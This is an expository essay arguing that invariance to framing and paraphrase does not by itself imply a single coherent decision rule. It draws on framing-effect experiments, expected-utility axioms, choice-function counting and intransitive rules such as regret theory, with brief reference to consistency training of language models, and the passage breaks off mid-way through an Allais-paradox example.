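# Whether invariance to framing and paraphrase implies a single global decision rule

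## What framing invariance and coherence mean

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, values and choices should fit together. One of its requirements, framing invariance, is that an agent should give the same answer to the same problem however it is worded. Other requirements, together called coherence, concern whether answers to different problems are consistent with each other. For example, an agent should not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it should not pick an option that is worse than another in every possible circumstance. Framing invariance does not by itself show that an agent is close to coherent, or that it applies one rule everywhere.

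People break framing invariance easily, and psychologists call the result a framing effect. A standard example concerns the treatment of lung cancer. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read the results as survival figures. Of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 people having radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other respondents read the same results as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, against 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of the 247 people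 in the survival frame favoured radiation, against 44% of the 336 people in the mortality frame. (The whole study had 1,153 respondents. The others presumably saw versions that left the treatments unnamed or gave life expectancies instead.)

The survival and mortality versions carry the same information, since every number in one is 100 minus the corresponding number in the other. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that radiation's main advantage, that nobody dies during treatment, seems larger as a fall in the risk of death from 10% to 0% than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the framing than patients.

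*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes a disease that will kill 600 people and two programmes to fight it. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of 152 respondents took the certain option. When the certain option read "400 people will die", 22% of 155 respondents took it. Different people saw the two versions, so these results alone do not show anyone contradicting themselves, but the effect also appears when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents who saw the conflict were puzzled, and even after rereading the problems they wanted both to keep their two answers and to be consistent.

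### Policies, descriptions and problems

Stating the requirement exactly takes a little vocabulary. A *description* is a particular text, such as the survival version of the lung-cancer question. An *equivalence relation* is the rule that determines which descriptions count as the same problem, and a *problem* is what all the descriptions in one such group have in common. A *policy* is a function from described problems to answers, or to probabilities of answers. Write f for the policy and d ~ d′ when two descriptions belong to the same problem. Then *framing invariance* is the condition

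f(d) = f(d′) whenever d ~ d′.

Economists and philosophers also call framing invariance "description invariance" or "extensionality". A policy that gives probabilities meets this condition only if it gives the same probabilities for every description of the same choice. If we treat the lung-cancer respondents as a single policy, it fails the condition, because its probability of choosing radiation is 0.18 under one description and 0.44 under another.

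*Paraphrase invariance* is weaker. It requires equal answers just when two descriptions differ only in wording, such as a synonym, a different order of clauses, or an active verb in place of a passive one. Tversky and Kahneman point out that listeners recode sentences this way without effort when they understand speech, but that this ability does not automatically carry over to choice. Recoding "90 live" as "10 die" takes a subtraction, and restating a $100 gain as total wealth requires knowing what the person owned beforehand. A framing-invariant policy gives the same answer across all of these changes, if the equivalence relation includes them. A policy that is only paraphrase-invariant may ignore synonyms but still answer differently when a gain is restated as final wealth.

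Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008) models each choice situation as a set of alternatives together with a frame, which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but may still affect the choice. The order of names on a ballot is a frame, and so is the option that an online shop preselects. In their terms, a policy is framing-invariant if changing the frame never changes the choice from a given set. They warn that information relevant to the assessment is not part of the frame. For example, a matchmaker who picks a husband for one woman and then for another faces two different problems, because the woman's identity matters to the assessment. Framing invariance therefore has no content until someone specifies which situations count as equivalent, and people disagree about that.

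### The coherence properties

We can treat a policy as preferring A to B if it picks A when offered the two. Framing invariance is about whether the policy gives the same answer to one problem under different descriptions, while the coherence properties are about how its preferences over different options, or its choices from different sets, relate to each other.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who neither prefers one outcome nor considers them equally good has incomplete preferences.

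*Transitivity* requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual argument against such a cycle is the money pump. An owner of A with these preferences will pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and will end up with the original car and less money.

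*Dominance* requires an agent to prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state of the world (every way things might turn out) and better in at least one. Kahneman and Tversky offered 86 people a choice between two gambles: a 25% chance to win $240 with a 75% chance to lose $760, or a 25% chance to win $250 with a 75% chance to lose $750. All 86 chose the second, which is $10 better whatever happens if the same draw settles both gambles.

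*Independence* requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. In symbols, if the agent prefers A to B, then for any C and any probability p above zero the agent prefers

pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C,

where pA + (1 − p)C means A with probability p and C otherwise. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should therefore prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, call independence the most demanding axiom of expected utility theory. Three rhesus monkeys in their experiments, choosing between gambles for drinks, often failed it.

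*Continuity* means that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C should be exactly as good as B. Let A be death, B an ordinary day, and C an ordinary day plus $10. Many people feel that no odds could make a gamble between death and $10 acceptable, which would violate continuity. But the same people accept such a gamble when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, because crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

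*Menu-independence* requires that adding or removing an unchosen option not change the choice among the rest. A diner in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) violates this requirement by choosing apple pie over brownies, but switching to brownies on learning that crème caramel is also available. One can usually remove such a conflict by redefining the alternatives, for instance by treating apple pie on a short menu and apple pie on a long one as different options.

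### The expected-utility theorem

Four of these properties together amount to a familiar rule, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s. Let a lottery L give outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let a *utility function* u assign a number to each outcome. The *expected utility* of the lottery is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) must be ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. Preferences between lotteries therefore measure how far apart the outcomes are in utility, while a ranking alone gives only their order.

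The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, so any other function that works has the form au + b with a positive. The theorem also implicitly assumes *reduction*, meaning that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

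The theorem describes an agent's preferences as an observer would see them, and the agent need not calculate anything. Dominance and menu-independence are not among the four premises, but they follow from the rule. Dominance follows because improving the outcome in one state that has positive probability, and worsening it in none, raises expected utility. Menu-independence follows because an option with the highest expected utility on a menu still has the highest after someone removes another option.

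Most real decisions, unlike lotteries, do not come with given probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers these decisions. His agent ranks acts, each of which gives some outcome in each state of the world. From a longer list of axioms about that ranking, Savage derived a utility function and a unique probability function such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. The probability function represents the agent's beliefs.

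### Tversky and Kahneman's ranking

Tversky and Kahneman identify four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory and rank them by normative appeal, or how strong the case is that each binds a rational agent. Cancellation ranks lowest. It says that an agent can disregard any state in which the options yield the same outcome, and independence is one formal version of it. Many theorists had given up cancellation by 1986, after counterexamples by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. Transitivity ranks second lowest, and Tversky and Kahneman think it is also open to question, because if people anticipate regret, the value of an option depends on what they turned down to get it. They regard the top two, dominance and invariance, as essential, and invariance as the only assumption that every theorist accepts.

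Invariance rarely appears on the list of axioms. Tversky and Kahneman write that it is so basic that it is "tacitly assumed in the characterization of options". In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, the agent chooses among lotteries, and a lottery is a list of outcomes and probabilities with no wording attached. If one description gives the chance of survival and another gives the matching chance of death, both describe the same lottery before any axiom applies, so the agent has no way to treat them differently.

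Invariance is less closely tied to expected utility than this suggests. The standard derivations of expected utility assume invariance. One could argue from invariance to expected utility only if invariance also implied transitivity and cancellation, and the alternative theories that Tversky and Kahneman cite suggest it doesn't. About a dozen of them abandon cancellation, and most of those keep the other three principles. Others abandon transitivity while keeping invariance and dominance.

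In experiments, violations of invariance and dominance tend to occur together. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to consider at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000. Of these people, 84% chose the sure gain, 87% chose the risky loss, and 73% chose both. But the sure gain and the risky loss add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, which all 86 people who saw it as a single gamble rejected. Tversky and Kahneman infer that failures of invariance are likely to produce violations of dominance, and vice versa. Their finding is about people who assess gains and losses separately, so it leaves open whether a policy that treated all descriptions alike would have to respect dominance.

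### Four meanings of "a single global decision rule"

Whether framing invariance implies a single global decision rule depends on what the phrase means, and it has at least four readings.

On the weakest, the policy has one answer per problem. This is framing invariance over again, so the implication holds trivially.

A more demanding reading requires a single preference ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking of all the options that determines every choice. If there are finitely many options, preferences form such a ranking exactly when each option can be assigned a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so they do not determine how the agent should weigh risks.

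Savage's theorem describes an agent with one utility function, which represents its values, and one probability function, which represents its beliefs. The agent uses the same two functions to maximise expected utility whether it is betting on a horse, buying insurance or choosing a career. Such an agent has a single preference ordering, but an agent can have a single preference ordering without maximising expected utility.

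A "single global decision rule" can also mean a single decision theory. Calculating expected utility requires the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses a certain act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two main accounts of that probability. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, so the act counts as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Two agents with the same values and beliefs could therefore choose differently if one follows the evidential theory and the other the causal one.

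Framing invariance alone implies only one of the four readings of "a single global decision rule", namely that each problem gets one answer. Further premises can narrow the gap to the other three, but the premises needed depend on the reading.

The question now applies to language models too, because researchers have begun training them to ignore rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) states nearly the same condition as above, f(x) = f(T(x)) for any meaning-preserving change T, and gives evidence that models often violate it under ordinary rephrasing. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train models to respond alike with and without irrelevant cues in the prompt. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that optimising a model for self-consistency can "enforce globally coherent model behavior". Their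 definition of self-consistency includes logical relations between answers to different questions as well as invariance to rewording, so their claim does not rest on invariance alone.

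## Why invariance alone leaves the rule open

Framing invariance never compares a policy's answers to different problems, so an invariant policy can answer each problem without regard to any other.

### The factorisation result

Let π(d) be the problem to which description d belongs. A policy f is invariant exactly when there is a function g from problems to answers such that

f(d) = g(π(d)) for every description d.

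Moreover, any function g at all gives an invariant policy in this way.

For the proof, first suppose that f(d) = g(π(d)) for some g. If d ~ d′, then π(d) = π(d′), so f(d) = f(d′) and f is invariant. This holds for every g. Conversely, suppose that f is invariant. For each problem P, pick any description d in P and set g(P) = f(d). The choice of d doesn't matter because f has the same value for every description in P, so g is well defined and f(d) = g(π(d)).

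The result is standard, and *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) includes it as a lemma about functions that are constant on equivalence classes. For decision theory, the important part is the freedom to choose g. If m problems have k₁, k₂, …, kₘ possible answers, there are k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ invariant policies, which is also the number of ways to answer the problems independently of one another.

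The equivalence relation must be defined independently of the policy's answers. If two descriptions counted as the same problem whenever the policy answered them alike, every policy would be invariant. Grouping descriptions by whether their answers are close doesn't work either, because closeness isn't transitive. If a policy recommends surgery with probability 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 on three descriptions, and answers match when they differ by at most 0.05, then the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) suggests fixing a partition of the descriptions and then limiting how far answers may vary within each cell. This requires only near-invariance, which constrains the rule even less than invariance does.

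### A stable cycle

Suppose a policy advises someone who is choosing between three flats, Ash, Beech and Cedar. It faces three pairwise questions, each in three wordings. For Ash and Beech, these are "Should I rent Ash or Beech?", "Of Beech and Ash, which would suit me better?" and "I can have Beech or Ash. Pick one." The other two pairs get the same wordings with the names changed. The policy gives these answers:

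- Ash over Beech, in all three wordings
- Beech over Cedar, in all three wordings
- Cedar over Ash, in all three wordings

A policy might prefer Ash to Beech, Beech to Cedar, and Cedar to Ash, however each question is worded. This policy is invariant, but its preferences form a cycle. A tester who compared a thousand paraphrases of each question would find no variation, and would see the cycle only by comparing the answers to the three questions. Reversing the third answer in all its wordings would produce the ranking Ash, Beech, Cedar, and the policy would be just as invariant.

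With two possible answers to each of nine texts, there are 2⁹ = 512 policies. Only 2³ = 8 of them are invariant, and 2 of those 8 are cyclic. Invariance eliminates the other 504 policies, but it has no effect on how common cycles are. If we drew a policy at random from all 512 and asked each question in one wording, the chance of a cycle would also be 2 in 8.

Policies that answer with probabilities give the same fraction. Their three probabilities, one for each pair of options, define a point in a cube. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reports that 0.75 of the cube is compatible with what it calls weak utility, meaning that each option can be given a number so that the policy picks the option with the higher number at least half the time. In the remaining quarter, the policy's majority choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

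### Counting choice functions

A policy may also face menus of more than two options. A *choice function* picks one option from every menu. Three flats give four menus with more than one option, the three pairs and the full set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Six of these maximise a strict ordering of the flats, one for each possible ordering, and the other 18 maximise none. Of those 18, six have a pairwise cycle. The other twelve rank the flats consistently in pairs but pick something other than the top flat from the full set, which violates menu-independence.

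With four options there are six pairs, four triples and one full set, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. Only 24 of them, about 0.12%, always pick the highest-ranked available option under a single ordering. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) gives the general formula and reports that the share falls to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with five options and 6 × 10⁻²⁶ with six.

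Giarlotta and colleagues also prove a broader result. A property is *hereditary* if a choice function that has it keeps it when we restrict the function to fewer options. Maximising an ordering is hereditary, for example. For any hereditary property that some choice function lacks, the share of choice functions that have the property tends to zero as the number of options grows. Suppose we divide thirty options into ten separate triples. A choice function that maximises an ordering must do so within each triple, and a quarter of the possible choice functions on a triple do. The triples are independent, so at most (1/4)¹⁰ of the choice functions on thirty options, or about one in a million, maximise an ordering. They apply the theorem to thirteen models, most of which economists designed to be more lenient than a single ordering. One of these describes people who overlook some of the options,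 and with 16 options it accounts for at most one choice function in 100 million.

The count gives every choice function equal weight, whereas people and machines presumably acquire their choices by processes that favour some patterns over others, so these shares do not estimate how often real policies are incoherent. But if orderings are common in practice, something other than invariance has to explain it, since an invariant policy can have any of the 20,736 choice functions on four options.

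### When the frame makes no difference

Salant and Rubinstein's framework shows which further conditions would produce an ordering. Their *extended choice function* c(A, f), which here is the policy, picks an option from menu A when the frame is f. In one of their examples, a person goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is. The order of the list is the frame, and changing it can change the choice from the same menu.

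If the frame makes no difference, c(A, f) = c(A, g) for any two frames f and g, so we can drop the frame and write c(A), an ordinary choice function. This is the factorisation result again, with the pair (A, f) as the description and the menu A as the problem.

To obtain a transitive relation, Salant and Rubinstein add two conditions:

- *Salient Consideration*: for each frame there is an ordering, and the policy picks the top option on the menu according to that ordering.
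- *γ-extended*: if the policy picks x from A in one frame and x from B in some frame, then there is a frame in which it picks x from A and B combined.

Salant and Rubinstein prove that if a policy meets both conditions, the options it picks from a menu in at least one frame are exactly those that nothing else on the menu beats, according to some transitive relation. The relation may be incomplete. It becomes complete if we strengthen γ-extended to *γ⁺-extended*, which requires that if the policy picks x from A and y from B, and y is also in A, then in some frame it picks x from A and B combined.

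γ-extended excludes, for example, the choices of a person who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. This person follows an ordering in each mood. Given three options, they would choose the middle one over the best in a bad mood and over the worst in a good mood, but they never choose it when all three are available.

For an invariant policy, Salient Consideration amounts to the claim that one ordering determines every choice, so it can't be a premise in an argument for that claim. And γ-extended doesn't rule out a cycle. If the cyclic policy chooses Ash from the full set of flats, it meets γ-extended, because it never picks the same flat from two menus and then rejects it when we combine them.

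The stronger condition γ⁺-extended does rule out the cycle. Since the policy picks Ash over Beech and Beech over Cedar, the condition requires it to pick Ash from all three. But since it also picks Cedar over Ash, the condition requires it to pick Beech from all three as well. An invariant policy that meets γ⁺-extended must maximise an ordering. The same argument excludes cycles in general, and if the policy picked x from a menu but y from the pair of x and y, combining the pair with the menu would require it to pick y from the menu. But γ⁺-extended is a coherence condition relating the answers to three different menus, and invariance doesn't imply it.

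### How many orderings a policy needs

A policy that doesn't maximise a single ordering might still come close to doing so. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, propose a measure of how close. A set of orderings rationalises a choice function if every choice is the top option on its menu according to at least one of them. Their measure, r(c), is the smallest number of orderings in such a set, and it equals 1 when the policy maximises a single ordering. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) credits the 2002 paper with setting the framework for much of the next two decades of work on bounded rationality.

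With N options, r(c) is at most N − 1. To prove this, let b be an option that the policy does not choose from the full set. For each of the other N − 1 options a, we use an ordering with a first and b second. If the policy picks some a other than b from a menu, the ordering headed by a explains the choice. If it picks b, the menu can't be the full set, so some option is missing. The ordering headed by that missing option ranks b highest among the available options, so it explains the choice.

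For the cyclic policy that picks Ash from the full set, we can take b to be Beech. The two orderings can be (Ash, Beech, Cedar) and (Cedar, Beech, Ash). The first explains every choice except Cedar over Ash, which the second explains.

Kalai and colleagues also show that as the number of options N grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than the maximum of N − 1 orderings tends to zero. Their bound already puts that share below 0.2% when N is 20. So a typical invariant policy needs almost as many rankings as there are options, not just two or three sensible ones.

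However, a simple rule can require many preference orderings. Suppose a voter places all the candidates on a left–right axis and always picks the median one from menus with an odd number of candidates. The voter follows this single rule everywhere, but with 10,000 candidates, the bounds in the paper imply that it requires more than 9,400 orderings.

*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) criticises the measure because it distinguishes poorly between choice functions on large sets, nearly all of which get the maximum score, and because the same orderings can explain quite different behaviour. The flats illustrate the second criticism. The orderings Ash, Beech, Cedar and Cedar, Beech, Ash rank every pair in opposite ways, so together they can explain any pairwise choice. They can also explain choosing either Ash or Cedar from the full set. They are therefore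 compatible with 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 24 choice functions, some cyclic and some not. To predict what the policy will do, we would also need to know which ordering it applies to each menu.

### Canonical representation and linear evaluation

Tversky and Kahneman describe two mechanisms that would make people's preferences invariant. The first is a *canonical representation*, in which the agent converts every formulation of a gamble into one standard form, such as a list of final outcomes and their probabilities, and evaluates only that form. In the lung-cancer problem, the agent could convert all the figures into survival rates. The second is to rank gambles by their actuarial value, which is the probability-weighted average payoff and is therefore linear in both probability and money.

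A canonical representation corresponds to π in the factorisation result. It maps every description of a problem to the same form, but the agent still needs a function g from forms to answers, and g can be anything. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would have avoided the dominated pair of gambles if they had added up the outcomes of the two decisions before evaluating them. That is plausible for people, who prefer more money to less and choose correctly once they see the totals. An agent that preferred less money could also add up the outcomes and then take the dominated gamble every time.

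Linear evaluation works without any conversion. In the lung-cancer problem, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights on being alive after treatment, after one year and after five years. Radiation's score minus surgery's is

10w₁ + 9w₂ − 12w₃.

If the agent counts deaths as negative instead of survivors as positive, the difference stays the same, because each number becomes 100 minus itself and the hundreds cancel. In the money gambles, the sure gain is worth $240 and the risky gain averages $250, while both losses average −$750. An agent that chooses by average value takes the risky gain whether it considers the two decisions separately or together, so it never ends up with the dominated pair.

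For gambles over money, linear evaluation fixes the rule completely, though in the medical case it leaves the three weights open. The agent ranks money gambles by average payoff, so its preferences are transitive and satisfy dominance and independence. Invariance is only one consequence of linearity and does not fix the rule by itself.

Avoiding dominated combinations doesn't quite require linearity. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove that a person who evaluates each decision separately will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions unless their preferences have constant absolute risk aversion. Such a person would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however much money they already had. Ranking by average payoff is the special case with no risk aversion. In a laboratory experiment with real stakes, 28% of participants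 chose dominated combinations. The theorem narrows the rule a great deal, but it assumes that people evaluate decisions separately and avoid dominated combinations, which is much more than assuming indifference to wording.

### Relabelled options

Sometimes a policy should change its answer when the text of a question changes. Suppose a question lists two flats, Ash as option 1 and Beech as option 2, and the policy answers "1". If we swap the numbers, the policy must answer "2" to keep recommending Ash. If it answers "1" again, its text is the same but its recommendation has changed from Ash to Beech.

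The condition that fits this case is *equivariance*, which Pres and colleagues write as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g now stands for a change to the input and g′ for the corresponding change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged. In the example, g swaps the numbers in the question and g′ swaps "1" and "2" in the answer. Pres and colleagues also recommend combining any consistency objective with an ordinary training objective "to prevent trivial solutions". For instance, a model that gives the same reply to every prompt is perfectly invariant.

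Equivariance under relabelling constrains the rule no more than invariance does. If we translate each numbered answer back into the name of a flat, an equivariant policy becomes an invariant one, and any choice function can result. When the choice is between Ash and Beech, for example, the cyclic policy can pass the test by always answering with whatever number Ash has.

It matters that only the labels move and the options stay the same. Suppose instead that swapping the flats themselves had to swap the choice. The menu {Ash, Beech} is the same after the swap, so a policy that chose Ash from it would also have to choose Beech. Giarlotta and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every rearrangement of the options. Take the menu of all the options that the rearrangement moves. The menu is the same set afterwards, so the policy's choice from it must stay the same, but every option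 on it has moved. No choice function can therefore treat all its options as interchangeable. A policy that answers with probabilities can, but only by giving every option on a menu an equal chance.

### One rule for medicine and another for money

Suppose a policy uses *maximin* for medical problems, choosing the option with the best worst outcome, and maximises expected value for problems about money. Treatment P gives a patient five more years of life for certain. Treatment Q gives twenty years with probability 0.9 and one year with probability 0.1. The policy chooses P because its worst outcome is five years and Q's is one, although Q gives 18.1 years on average. In a money problem, the options are $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,000 with probability 0.9 and $100 with probability 0.1. The policy chooses the gamble, which is worth $1,810 on average.

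Suppose the policy first converts every description into a canonical form that lists the outcomes, their probabilities and whether they are medical or financial. It then gives the same answer whether the doctor speaks of survival or mortality, and whether the bank speaks of gains or final wealth. The policy is invariant under every rewording, provided that it classifies a problem as medical or financial by what is at stake, not by vocabulary.

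If no menu mixes treatments with sums of money, this policy even has a single preference ordering. We can rank the treatments by maximin, rank the gambles by expected value, and put one list above the other. But it doesn't maximise expected utility across both domains. Under maximin, no gamble between one year and twenty years is as good as five years for certain, which violates continuity.

"Maximin for medicine, expected value for money" could be called a single rule that applies everywhere. In that sense every invariant policy has a single global rule, since the function g always exists, but g could be a list of unrelated answers. The two-part rule also doesn't cover decisions about how much to pay for a treatment. The policy needs a further instruction for those, and any instruction that depends only on the problem will keep it invariant.

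## Invariant rules that break transitivity, independence, dominance or menu-independence

The cyclic policy for choosing flats was just a list of answers, but many simple rules are also both invariant and incoherent. The answer under each rule below depends only on the payoffs, their probabilities and, in some cases, which payoffs occur together. Rewording a problem changes none of these, so it can't change the answer. Each rule still breaks at least one coherence property, and several have serious defenders.

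### Transitivity

Suppose three gambles each pay one of three amounts with equal probability:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9
- B pays $1, $6 or $8
- C pays $3, $5 or $7

The rule is to take the gamble that is more likely to pay more, treating the draws as independent. Comparing A with B gives nine equally likely pairs of payoffs. A's $2 and $4 each beat only B's $1, while A's $9 beats all three of B's payoffs, so A wins in 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 pairs. B beats C in 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 pairs, and C beats A in 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pairs. Someone following the rule would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, with a winning probability of 5/9 in each comparison. The cycle arises because the rule depends on how often a gamble wins and not on how much it wins by. All three gambles pay $5 on average.

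Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, defend the rule with the example of a broker who earns a reward if the portfolio she picks does better than the alternative. Portfolio 1 yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, portfolio 2 yields $3 million for certain, and portfolio 3 yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. Portfolio 1 beats portfolio 2 with probability 2/3, portfolio 2 beats portfolio 3 with probability 2/3, and portfolio 3 beats portfolio 1 with probability 5/9. If the broker relied on transitivity to choose between portfolios 1 and 3, she would take portfolio 1 and have only a 4/9 chance of the reward.

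If we replace 2/3 with q in this example, portfolio 3 beats portfolio 1 with probability 1 − q². The three winning probabilities are equal when q = 1 − q², which gives q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła, who described the paradox in 1959, showed that the smallest winning probability in a cycle of three independent gambles can't be higher than this.

The broker always takes the higher chance of the reward, so her preferences are transitive in that respect. They form a cycle only if we treat the portfolios as the options and ignore what each competes against. The example therefore defends the rule well for contests, but someone who simply keeps the payoff needs another reason to care about winning.

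Regret theory offers such a reason. David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed in 1982 that people compare what they get with what the rejected option would have given them. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, state the rule as follows. If the state j has probability pⱼ, the agent prefers X to Y when

p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) > 0.

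Here u is a utility function, and Q measures how much a difference in utility matters, with Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q(d) = d, this is just expected utility. If Q grows faster than d, large differences count for more than their size, and cycles become possible. Take three equally likely states and these utilities:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 3 |
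| Z | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Let Q(d) = d² when d is positive. X is better than Y by 2 in state 1 and worse by 1 in each of the other two states. Since 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, the agent prefers X. The same calculation favours Y over Z and Z over X. All three options have the same expected utility. A person who always chose the option that was better in more states would have the opposite cycle, preferring Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z.

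Loomes and Sugden argued that taking regret into account is not irrational. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, compare intransitive cycles to those that majority voting can produce, with the attributes of the gambles in place of the voters, and also conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. Most theorists disagree, as Fishburn (1988) admits in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, where he rejects transitivity as a requirement of rationality.

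Preferences can cycle even when the options involve no risk. Fishburn describes a 1954 study in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three possible marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the same direction. May explained the pattern as choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. Random answers would have produced about as many cycles, but split between the two directions.

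It is less clear how often people have intransitive preferences between gambles. Baillon and colleagues measured the regret functions of 54 students and gave each student choices for which that student's function predicted cycles. They found few cycles and couldn't rule out random error as the cause. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, tested 289 people, very few of whom repeated a cycle when they faced the same choices again. But in one of Butler and Pogrebna's eleven sets of lotteries, about 60% of participants gave cyclic answers. People whose preferences were always transitive but varied at random would give such answers at most 8/27, or about 30%, of the time. The most common cycle in that set ran in the opposite direction to the one the most-probable-winner rule predicts, so the result supports intransitivity but not that rule.

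### The money pump

The main argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A seller could charge someone who follows the most-probable-winner rule 50 cents for each swap. The fees don't affect the comparisons, because the nine payoffs are all at least $1 apart. An owner of gamble A who swaps it for C, then B, then A again is $1.50 poorer. Four rounds cost $6, more than the gamble pays on average.

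Responding to each offer in the same way however it is phrased doesn't protect the person, because the seller doesn't need to reword anything. The argument instead assumes that the person considers each offer in isolation, keeps the same preferences throughout, and is irrational if such a series of trades would leave them worse off.

One reply is that a sensible person would look ahead. Suppose the owner of A knows that exactly three offers are coming: C for A, then B for C, then A for B. They can work out that accepting B for C would leave them with A, because they would then swap B for A. They prefer C to A, so they pay 50 cents for C and refuse the next offer. However, Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a seller who renews refused offers can still exploit some people who look ahead.

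Fishburn also objects that the pump involves strategy and deception, which go beyond the original choice, and he doubts that a sensible person who understood the game would play it. He also argues that cyclic preferences can still guide a choice if the agent considers random mixtures of the options. Suppose the agent draws one of the three gambles above at random, each with probability 1/3. Against A, the mixture has even chances if the draw is A, loses with probability 5/9 if it is B, and wins with probability 5/9 if it is C, so overall it is exactly as likely to win as to lose. The same holds against B and C, so nothing beats the mixture. But if the agent draws A, they again prefer C, so they need some reason to stick with A.

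### Independence

Maurice Allais's best-known challenge to expected utility uses four options. We can state them as prizes for a ticket that someone draws at random from 100:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| M | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| N | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

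Many people prefer K to L, because K makes them rich for certain, and N to M, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected-utility rule gives both answers. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, preferring K to L means that

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, or 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring N to M means that

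0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, or 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These inequalities contradict each other whatever the utilities are.

*Rank-dependent utility* allows both answers. The rule starts from the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the gain in utility, multiplied by a function w of the probability of getting at least that outcome. Let w(p) = p², and let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Each step is then worth 1, so the value of an option is

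w(chance of at least $1 million) + w(chance of $5 million).

The four options come out as follows:

- K: 1² + 0² = 1
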